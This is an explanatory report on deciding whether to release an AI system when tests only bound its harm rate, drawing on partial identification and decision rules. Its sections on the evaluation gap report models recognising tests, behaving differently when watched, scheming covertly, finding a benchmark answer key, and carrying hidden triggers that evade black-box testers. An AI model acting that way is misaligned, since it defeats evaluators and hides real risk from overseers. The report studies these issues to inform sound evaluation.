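# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when evaluations only bound its harms

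## The deployment decision and the limits of test data

A deployment decision is the choice of whether to put an AI system into use, and how widely. The company that built the system usually makes this decision, sometimes under a regulator who can forbid or restrict the release. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that the developer or an outside body runs before release. Testers give the system questions, tasks and deliberate attacks, and count how often it does something harmful. These counts rarely show how much harm the system will do once the public has it. Often the results are consistent with anything from a release that does clear good to one that does more harm than good, and repeating the same tests does not narrow this range.

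Econometrics, the branch of economics that deals with inference from data, has a method for working out ranges of this kind, and decision theory has several rules for acting on them. The method and the rules are older than modern AI, and most of their worked examples concern surveys, medical treatment and public policy.

### The options and what they are worth

The developer can withhold the system, release it in full, or release it only to some users or for some uses. It can also move a system from one of these options to another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and opened to limited internal use. During that use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access and then used the failures to build new evaluations.

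In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the standard way to describe such a choice. A decision maker has a set of possible actions and a list of "states of nature", the different ways the world might be, but does not know which state is true. A welfare function, written w(c, s), gives the value of taking action c when state s is true.

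In the deployment decision, the actions are to withhold the system or release it at some scale, and the states are the possible rates of harm. Welfare here means *net welfare*, the benefits of deployment minus its harms, with withholding set at zero. The zero is only a reference point. Withholding a useful system forgoes a net benefit, which the calculation counts as positive net welfare for release.

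Two judgements must come before any calculation. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) has society specify what counts as welfare and researchers specify which states are possible. The second task is hard because decision theory deals with known unknowns, so a kind of harm that nobody has listed does not affect the result.

An action is *dominated* if another action does at least as well in every state and better in some. Almost all decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated actions, even when the true state is unknown. A developer should therefore release a system if the whole range of net welfare from releasing it is above zero, and withhold it if the whole range is below zero. Dominance doesn't settle the choice when the range includes both positive and negative values.

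### Sampling error and partial identification

Suppose testers could sample at random from everything users will ever do with a system. If they test 1,000 uses and find harm in 10, they estimate a harm rate of 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If they test 100,000 uses and again find harm in 1%, the margin falls to about 0.06 points. This uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more data of the same kind, is called *sampling error*.

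Testers can usually reach only part of what users will do with an AI system. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance, in some cases because the test environment differs from the real one. A sample a hundred times larger would give a more precise estimate for the part testers can reach, but no information about the rest.

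This condition is called *partial identification*. The data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not narrow it to a single value. That range is the *identified set*, though this report mostly uses the plainer word *bounds*.

Econometricians trace the distinction between identification and statistics to a thought experiment that Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1949. He imagined a researcher who knows the full probability distribution behind the observations, as if the sample were unlimited. Any question this researcher still cannot answer is a problem of identification, and the rest is statistics. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* draws the practical consequence that analysis of identification sets an upper limit on what a finite sample can teach. Dominitz and Manski say that going beyond this limit requires either a different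 type of data or an assumption about what was not observed.

Real evaluations have both problems. The example in this report assumes that the testers ran enough tests to make sampling error negligible, because the questions that matter here remain even then.

### The range for a partly observed outcome

The basic calculation comes from *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988), a working paper that the *Journal of Human Resources* published in 1989. Manski used data from a study by Piliavin and Sosin, who wanted to know how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later. In late December 1985, interviewers in Minneapolis spoke to a random sample of homeless people that included 106 men. Six months later they could find 64 of those men, and 21 of them had a home.

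Nobody knew what had happened to the other 42 men, so the true share with a home had to be between 20% (21 of 106), if none of the 42 had one, and 59% (63 of 106), if all of them did. For women the range was wider, from 10% to 65%, because the interviewers had lost touch with more than half of them (17 of 31).

The general form needs one line of algebra. Let y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let z equal 1 when the researcher observes the outcome and 0 when it is missing. The average outcome in the population is a weighted average over the two groups:

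E(y) = E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1) + E(y | z = 0) · P(z = 0)

Here E stands for an average and P for a share of the population. Data reveal the average among the observed and the sizes of both groups. They reveal nothing about E(y | z = 0), the average among the missing, except that it cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the *missing-outcome interval*:

E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1) ≤ E(y) ≤ E(y | z = 1) · P(z = 1) + P(z = 0)

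Dominitz and Manski restate the same interval in their paper on artificial intelligence. Its width is P(z = 0), the unobserved share. Good results lower the interval, but no observed result can change its width. A developer who tested 70% of expected use and found no harm would still face a range 30 percentage points wide.

The interval also depends on the outcome having a minimum and a maximum. For an outcome between K₀ and K₁, the interval's width is (K₁ − K₀) times the unobserved share. If the outcome has no limit, the data alone don't restrict its average. In a deployment decision, somebody therefore has to set a limit on how bad a single harmful use can be before the method can bound welfare.

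The argument is simple but came late, and Manski suspected that econometricians had missed the use of bounds because they were attached to single estimates. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, reviewing the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour, had suggested a similarly cautious treatment of people who do not answer surveys. Manski recounts in his 2026 history of the field that Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting figures seemed to him too large to be useful. People have made the same complaint about the method ever since, and it is partly fair, because a range from 20% to 59% is not very informative. But the width of the range accurately measures how much the interviewers failed to find out.

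In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use bounds of this type to judge proposed changes to AI agents. They assign the lowest and highest possible outcomes to each logged run whose outcome the records cannot determine.

### A running example

This report uses one set of made-up numbers throughout. A developer has built an AI system and estimated how people will use it. The developer has run tests that cover 70% of expected use and found harm in 1% of uses in that part. The other 30% is untested. Each use brings 1 unit of benefit, and each harmful use also does 10 units of harm, for a net value of −9.

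The tested part contributes 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 to the overall harm rate. The harm rate in the other 30% is unknown, so that part could contribute anything from 0 to 0.3. The overall harm rate h therefore lies in [0.007, 0.307]. Net welfare per use is 1 − 10h, which lies in [−2.07, 0.93]. Over a million uses, full release could bring a gain of 930,000 units of welfare or a loss of 2.07 million, and all the developer's test results are consistent with both.

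Testing a larger share of expected use would help, but running more tests of the same kind would not. If the tested harm rate stayed at 1%, tests would have to cover about 91% of expected use before the lowest possible net welfare rose above zero. Release would then dominate withholding, and the developer would not need to assume anything about the untested uses.

Short of that, the developer can use what it knows about the untested part. Suppose the system has a filter, a separate program that blocks outputs it classes as harmful, and the developer knows that the filter stops at least half of harmful outputs on any traffic. Then even if the system tried to do harm in every untested use, the harm rate in those uses would be at most 50%, and the overall rate would be at most 0.007 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. Net welfare now lies in [−0.57, 0.93]. The tests ran with the filter on, so the measured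 1% still holds and the upper end of the range does not change.

This second range is the main case from here on. It leaves out some things a real developer would count, such as the benefit users lose when the filter blocks an answer. The range depends on the filter's guarantee holding "on any traffic". Measuring the filter only on the tested 70% would leave the developer as uncertain as before about the untested 30%, so the guarantee has to come from something other than those measurements, such as knowledge of how the filter works.

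### The price of assumptions

A developer could go further and assume that untested use is like tested use. The harm rate would then be 1% everywhere and net welfare would be exactly 0.90, which would settle the decision. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*, meaning that whether an outcome went unobserved has nothing to do with what the outcome was. For the Minneapolis men, it gives 21 out of 64, or 33%, instead of the range from 20% to 59%. It may be wrong there, since men who found homes could be easier or harder to trace than men who did not. In AI testing, the main concern is that untested use is more harmful, because testers tend to leave out uses that are rare, long or hard to imitate, and nobody has shown that these are as safe as the rest.

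In a 2003 book, Manski named this trade-off the *law of decreasing credibility*: the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion. The law is a maxim, but it holds strictly when one assumption implies another. If the untested harm rate is exactly 1%, it is also at most 50%, so the first claim can never be more believable than the second. The developer who assumes nothing gets a range 3 units wide, the developer who trusts the filter gets a range 1.5 units wide, and the developer who treats all use alike gets a single number, which is the least credible of the three conclusions.

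The law does not specify how much credibility falls as assumptions get stronger. Manski concedes that credibility is hard to define, and reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* explains "credible" by "believable" and "believable" by "credible". In practice, people have to argue over each assumption on its merits. Dominitz and Manski warn against two mistakes. One is "incredible certitude", which is drawing a precise conclusion from assumptions nobody can defend. The other, which they call nihilism, is ignoring credible information. A developer with a filter that works on all traffic would make the second mistake by reasoning from the range that starts at −2.07.

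### From a range to a choice

Manski (2000), in *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity*, formally connected the study of bounds with the study of decisions, which had long been largely separate. He took the term *ambiguity* from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. It means that the possible states of the world are known but have no agreed probabilities, a condition other writers call deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty. Manski wrote that "identification problems generate ambiguity in decision making". If even unlimited data of the available kind would leave a range of possible values, and the best action differs from one end of the range to the other, the decision maker cannot determine the best action by testing longer.

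The idea was already a few years old by then. In *Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (1996) argued that planners who choose treatments ordinarily face ambiguity, because they know too little about how people respond. His conference paper *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (Manski, 1999) discussed several rules for choosing under ambiguity, though not minimax regret, which he later came to prefer. One was the "imputation rule", under which the decision maker picks a convenient value for the unknown and acts as if it were true. A developer that applies its 1% to all traffic is following that rule. Manski dates the connection itself to 2000, and an independent literature review, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), also credits the 2000 article with first separating decisions under sampling uncertainty from decisions under partial identification.

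Three rules have attracted most of the attention since. In the formulas, c is the action under consideration and s a state.

The *worst-case rule*, or maximin, selects the action whose lowest possible welfare is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book.

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

The *Bayesian rule* assigns each state s a probability π(s) that expresses the decision maker's own beliefs, then selects the action with the highest expected welfare. Its origins date to the 1700s.

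max over c of [ sum over s of π(s) · w(c, s) ]

Leonard Savage proposed the *minimax-regret rule* in a 1951 review of Wald's book because he found the worst-case rule too pessimistic. *Regret* is the welfare lost by taking an action instead of the best one available in the true state. The rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the formula, d runs over all the available actions, so the first term inside the brackets is the highest welfare achievable in state s.

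min over c of { max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }

In the main case, a developer that withholds the system has a regret of 0.93 if untested use turns out to be harmless, because full release would have yielded 0.93. A developer that releases in full has a regret of 0.57 if half of untested use turns out to be harmful, because withholding would have been the best choice.

The minimax-regret rule gives different answers depending on whether the developer can deploy partially. In an *all-or-nothing choice*, the developer can only deploy fully or not at all. In a *fractional release*, it can deploy to a share of users or uses, and the theory treats full deployment with a given probability the same way. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the formula for the share. If the net welfare of withholding is set to zero, the share is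 the highest possible net welfare divided by the width of the range, or 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.57) = 0.62. The formula applies when benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the size of the release.

| Rule | Choice in the main case | Figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Withhold | Lowest net welfare is −0.57 with full release and 0 with withholding |
| Minimax regret, all-or-nothing | Release in full | Largest regret is 0.57 with full release and 0.93 with withholding |
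| Minimax regret, fractional | Release to 62% | Largest regret falls to about 0.35 |
| Bayesian | Release in full if the expected untested harm rate is below 31%; withhold if it is above | Expected net welfare is 0.93 minus 3 times the expected untested harm rate |

The worst-case rule gives the same answer when a partial release is possible, because releasing any share above zero could cause a loss. The Bayesian answer depends on the expected rate for the untested 30%, which the developer has to estimate because the tests don't provide it. Two developers with identical test results would make opposite choices if one expected a rate of 25% and the other expected 35%.

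## What AI evaluations leave undetermined

The running example has one hole in its evidence, the 30% of use that nobody tested. Real evaluations have more, and some of them affect the tested 70% as well. Together they produce the *evaluation gap*, the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use. It helps to consider the causes separately, because some leave the worst outcome uncertain and others the best. Part of the uncertainty about rare harms is sampling error, which more tests reduce.

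### The most a model can do

Many pre-release tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when testers try to get it to perform a task. If a model breaks into a test computer, it can break into computers of that kind, but testers learn much less if it fails, because it might have succeeded with clearer instructions, more attempts or better tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that capability tests put a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

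Their main example is old, but it shows roughly how large the problem can be. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer-security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

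Evaluations don't determine how bad or how good the results of deploying an AI system could be, because attackers may bring out harmful abilities that the testers missed and ordinary users may discover useful ones.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. If the danger comes from people misusing the model, testers only have to find more of what it can do than attackers can, not the most it can do. Testers have some advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or somebody steals them. The exception does not cover a system that causes harm without anyone directing it, because it could use abilities that no tester had brought out.

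### Test scores and real work

Scores can also mislead about benefits. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

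In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the earlier models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. They give several reasons why benchmark scores don't always reflect usefulness. Benchmark makers often want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

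Results also depend on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, which they made with 14 specialist partners. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, although they rated it poorly at software engineering. A developer therefore can't predict a system's benefits without knowing what work people will use it for.

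The running example sets the benefit of each use at 1 unit. If the developer knew only that the benefit was between 0.8 and 1.2, the main range would widen from [−0.57, 0.93] to [−0.77, 1.13].

### Behaviour that depends on the setting

A model may also behave differently on the same task when the situation looks like a test. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the year's main developments that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

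Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this part of the evaluation gap an exact definition. Take some property of a model's behaviour, such as the share of its answers that are harmful. Present the same tasks in test-like settings, with the formats and wording typical of benchmarks, and in deployment-like settings, which resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. Let P_T be the average in test-like settings and P_D the average in deployment-like ones. The *Evaluation Differential* is then

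ED = P_T − P_D

For a harmful behaviour, a negative value means that the model does more harm in use than in tests. The definition covers any difference in behaviour between the two settings, whatever the cause, and does not require the model to be "aware" of anything.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an averaged score does not determine the differential, which is the difference between how often a model shows a behaviour in test-like settings and in deployment-like ones. Suppose half of an evaluation takes place in each kind of setting, and the evaluator reports only the average. One model shows the behaviour every time in test-like settings and never in deployment-like ones. Another shows it half the time in both. Both models average 1/2, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Repeating the evaluation would still give 1/2 for both.

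The proof is sound, but an average of 1/2 is the least informative case. If the average harm rate over the same half-and-half mixture were 1%, P_T and P_D would add to 2%, so P_D, the rate in deployment-like settings, could not exceed 2%. The bound weakens as realistic settings become scarcer. If they make up a share w of the tests and the average is A, the upper bound on P_D is A/w. With an average of 1% and one realistic test in a hundred, P_D could be anything up to 100%. An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting the two averages separately, provided the realistic settings pass for ordinary use. However, some tasks exist only as tests, and nobody can build realistic versions of them for comparison.

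The paper's worked example concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. An evaluation finds scheming in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose test-like settings suppress the behaviour, so that the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result seemed to support it. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the 20 points to illustrate the arithmetic and did not measure them.

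Some conclusions from a test hold even if the model behaves very differently in ordinary use. A model that did something in a test can do it. If testers know that their conditions bring out more harm than ordinary use does, the measured rate is an upper limit on the rate in use. So the direction of the difference is useful to know even when its size is unknown.

In the running example, a differential would affect the tested 70%, which seemed secure. The main case assumes that the 1% harm rate measured in that part also holds in use. With a differential of −20 points, the rate in use would be 21%, and net welfare would lie in [−1.97, −0.47]. The developer should then withhold the system whatever happens in the untested 30%. Net welfare is negative even in the best case once the in-use rate in the tested part passes about 14%. A developer who trusted the filter but assumed nothing about the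 differential could only place net welfare between −4 and 1. From here on, the main case continues to assume no differential.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether models recognise tests, which is easier to study than whether they then behave differently in use.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accurately report their main recognition rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method trains one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is close to the original. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26% of problems. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding,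 such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. It was under 1% in real conversations that users had let Anthropic use for training.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes include details that are not in the transcript, and mistakes about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. The contrast between 26% and under 1% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

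Some models also write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of the transcripts of one evaluation, compared with roughly 1% for three other Claude models. Most of these remarks followed inconsistencies in the simulated results of the model's actions, which suggests that better simulations would reduce them. Anthropic still reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" for the later Claude Opus 4.8.

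A model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has registered. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. They used a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from messages by real users. Given one of each, the probe identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions also differed from the messages in subject, which may explain part of the probe's success. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of suspicion. Where signs did appear, their correlation with the probe's readings stayed below 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Testers who search transcripts for remarks about being tested could therefore easily miss a model's recognition of a test.

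A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a release only if it changes the model's behaviour. The clearest evidence that it can comes from experiments by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming had reduced covert behaviour but had also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests. The experiments show cause and effect, but only within an evaluation. Suppressing a model's reasoning about tests does not reproduce real use, and the size of the effect there remains unknown.

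Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that a question came from a benchmark, identified which one, then found and used the answer key. A developer that accepted the score would overestimate the benefit of release, so here the top of the range is too high. But the effect can be small. Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and marking them wrong lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

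### Rare harms and clean results

Suppose testers run n independent tests and find no harm at all. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate of harm were above the limit, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. Statisticians call this *zero-failure bound* the rule of three. It describes sampling error, so running ten times as many tests lowers the limit to about a tenth.

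In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the harm rate. A clean result on the largest suite lowers that bound to 0.14%, or 1 in 701. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass without a failure.

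| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1% by this standard. None is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1%, and at 0.01% testers should expect a clean result even from a harmful model. The calculation is based only on the size of the suites, some of which measure things other than harm, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests.

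Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. The eight suites' chances of detecting that difference would range from 15% to 59%.

These figures also make the suites seem more informative than they are, because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent. Suites often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. If the model fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is then about 2% instead of 0.57%.

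Skilled attackers can provide more evidence in fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that brings out harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to have the same effect, if testers were trying to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But even a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as only one trial, because the attacker bases each prompt on earlier answers. The testers must also know both percentages, which become unreliable if the model detects that the campaign is a test.

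Sampling error is negligible in the running example because a harmful use does only 10 units of harm, so release breaks even at a harm rate of 10%. If a harmful use did 100,000 units of harm, release would break even at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer would then need about 300,000 independent tests with no harmful results to show that the rate was below that.

Even those tests would limit the rate only for requests like the ones tested, so a clean result limits harm in use only if we assume a link between test requests and real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack suite with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. The suites were designed to resemble real attacks, but the comparison does not show whether they do, because the queries came from ordinary users.

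### Conditions that tests seldom reach

A self-driving car may meet snow on a handful of test drives and on nearly every trip once somebody in a snowy region buys it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this example to introduce a set of lower bounds on the error of *black-box* evaluators, meaning testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs. The system does more harm when a certain condition, the trigger, is present. The bounds use four symbols:

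- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the probability that a test contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a real use contains it, which is higher than ε.
- L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it, where every loss lies between 0 and 1.

The testers want to estimate the average loss in use. If they draw their tests at random from a fixed collection, then

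expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers unless the trigger is present. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, all m tests miss the trigger, in which case the testers' records are the same for both models. The two models' average losses in use differ by at least δL. Testers who cannot tell the models apart will place their estimate nearer the wrong value half the time, and will then be off by at least δL/2. Whatever method they use, their average error will therefore be at least δL/4 for one of the two models.

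Suppose the trigger occurs in 10% of real uses but only 1 in 100,000 tests, and it raises the loss from 0 to 1. After 10,000 tests, the bound is still 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The formula contains both kinds of uncertainty from the running example. If ε is above zero, the bound shrinks towards zero as m grows, as sampling error does. If ε is zero, the last factor stays at 1 and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the developer runs. This second kind of uncertainty is partial identification, and the untested 30% is an example. Even if testers found the trigger, they would still have to learn how often it comes up in use. The lower end of the welfare range therefore remains undetermined.

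Red teams do not draw their questions at random, so Srivastava also treats adaptive testers, who choose each question in light of earlier answers. Their bound is

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

Here the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so testers can't improve their chance of hitting it by choosing different questions. But such a trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in tests, which is why ε has replaced δ. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 2 in a million, an error that matters only if the harm is enormous. To get a large error against adaptive testers, Srivastava needs a trigger that someone with a cryptographic key can set off at every use, but that testers without the key have practically no chance of finding.

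### How far the impossibility results reach

Srivastava says that the proofs construct worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave like them. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) says that a related theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". The theorem assumes that testers observe only a finite set of situations, that models can respond to signs of a test, and that there are two models which behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere. No test of behaviour in those situations can then tell the two models apart, but this conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that such a pair exists.

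Such models are at least possible. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to produce one that complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the same request came without the signal. This result doesn't show how likely a developer's own training process is to produce such a model by accident. The missing-outcome interval has the same limitation. The developer in the main case cannot rule out harm in half of all untested uses, but that doesn't mean the developer should expect that much harm.

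One way to weaken the results is to make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the information that a model's inputs carry about which of the two it is in. If the inputs carry no such information, the model has to behave alike in both. Getting close to that is hard. A perfect clue carries about 0.69 natural units of information (nats) when test and use are equally likely. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, I would have to be no more than 0.00005. The recognition rates from Anthropic and from Heidari and colleagues suggest that current tests are nowhere near this.

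Testers with access to a model's internals may also be able to detect the mechanism behind a trigger without a long search for inputs that set it off. Srivastava measures the quality of a probe by γ, its rate of correct alarms plus its rate of correct all-clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has a γ of 1 and a useless one has 0. The number of samples needed for a given precision grows with 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the number needed. The result assumes that testers already know how accurate the probe is and have samples of actual use, which developers mostly lack before release. Anthropic's warning about false descriptions shows that the accuracy of such tools is hard to establish.

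## How assumptions narrow the bounds

The filter's guarantee narrowed the range in the main case, but not enough to settle the decision. If r is the harm rate in the untested 30% of use, net welfare per use is 0.93 − 3r, which is negative when r is above 31%. An assumption therefore settles the decision in favour of release only if it rules out all such values of r.

### From bounded outcomes to a single number

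| Assumption | Untested harm rate r | Net welfare per use |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded outcomes only | 0 to 100% | −2.07 to 0.93 |
| Filter stops at least half of harmful outputs | 0 to 50% | −0.57 to 0.93 |
| Filter, and untested use at least as harmful as tested use (monotonicity) | 1% to 50% | −0.57 to 0.90 |
| Untested harm at most 5 points above tested harm (bounded variation) | 0 to 6% | 0.75 to 0.93 |
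| Missing at random | 1% | 0.90 |

*Bounded outcomes* is the weakest assumption. Here it means only that a harmful use does no more than 10 units of harm.

A *monotonicity* assumption specifies the direction of a difference but not its size. A developer who thinks testers left out the more dangerous uses could assume that r is at least 1%. This slightly lowers the upper bound on net welfare but doesn't change the lower bound, so the decision remains open. The opposite assumption, that untested use is no more harmful than tested use, would put net welfare between 0.90 and 0.93 and settle the decision. But few people would believe it, given the kinds of use testers tend to leave out.

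Monotonicity narrows the bounds more in other problems, sometimes to a single value. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study decisions whose loss depends on how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. Trials can't measure these numbers directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Suppose 60% of patients survive without a treatment and 70% survive with it. The treatment may have saved 10% of patients and killed none, or saved 40% and killed 30%. Under monotonicity, the treatment never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, so it saved exactly 10%. Koch and Imai prove that when an outcome has only two values, any loss of this kind can be calculated from a randomised trial if we assume monotonicity.

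*Bounded variation* limits the size of the difference. If the untested average exceeds the tested average by at most δ, then

E(y) ≤ E(y | z = 1) + δ · P(z = 0)

If δ is 5 percentage points, the overall harm rate is at most 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 2.5%, and the net welfare from release is at least 0.75. Release then dominates withholding, so full release is the best choice under the worst-case, Bayesian and minimax-regret rules.

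Release dominates as long as δ is below 30 points, because the lowest possible net welfare is 0.90 − 3δ. The developer therefore doesn't need to defend the figure of 5 points. It helps to work out the 30-point threshold before arguing about the assumption, since two experts who put δ at 5 and 15 points would reach the same decision. The filter alone guarantees only that the difference is at most 49 points, which is above the threshold.

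An election poll shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. Dominitz and Manski use one from May 2024 with a response rate below 1.4%, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%. If they resembled the respondents, it was 54.4%. Bounded variation gives a range of intermediate width, but somebody has to choose δ. Past elections can inform that choice, and Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014. They caution that such evidence helps only if elections have not changed too much since. An AI developer could check how far harm in untested uses of its earlier releases exceeded harm in tested ones. The same caution applies, because a more capable model may attract new kinds of use.

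*Missing at random*, which sets r equal to the tested rate, is the strongest assumption in the table. It is well justified in an ideal randomised trial, where chance alone determines which outcomes go unobserved. A developer could create the same conditions by testing a random sample of all use, but before release there is no use to sample.

Economists became wary of assuming that outcomes are missing at random when they studied wages. People often turn down work that pays less than they are willing to accept, so the wages researchers never see are probably lower than the ones they do. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background variables and compare cases that match on them. Manski replied that this claim has no general foundation, and that outcomes can be missing at random given a few variables but not given a longer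 list. A developer who sorts use by language, topic and length therefore cannot assume that untested conversations in each category resemble the tested ones.

### What a randomised trial can establish

A well-designed trial can narrow a range without a debatable choice of δ. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either requires cash bail or releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm, scores people on their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, whether the judge saw the recommendation was random.

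The researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing somebody who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*.

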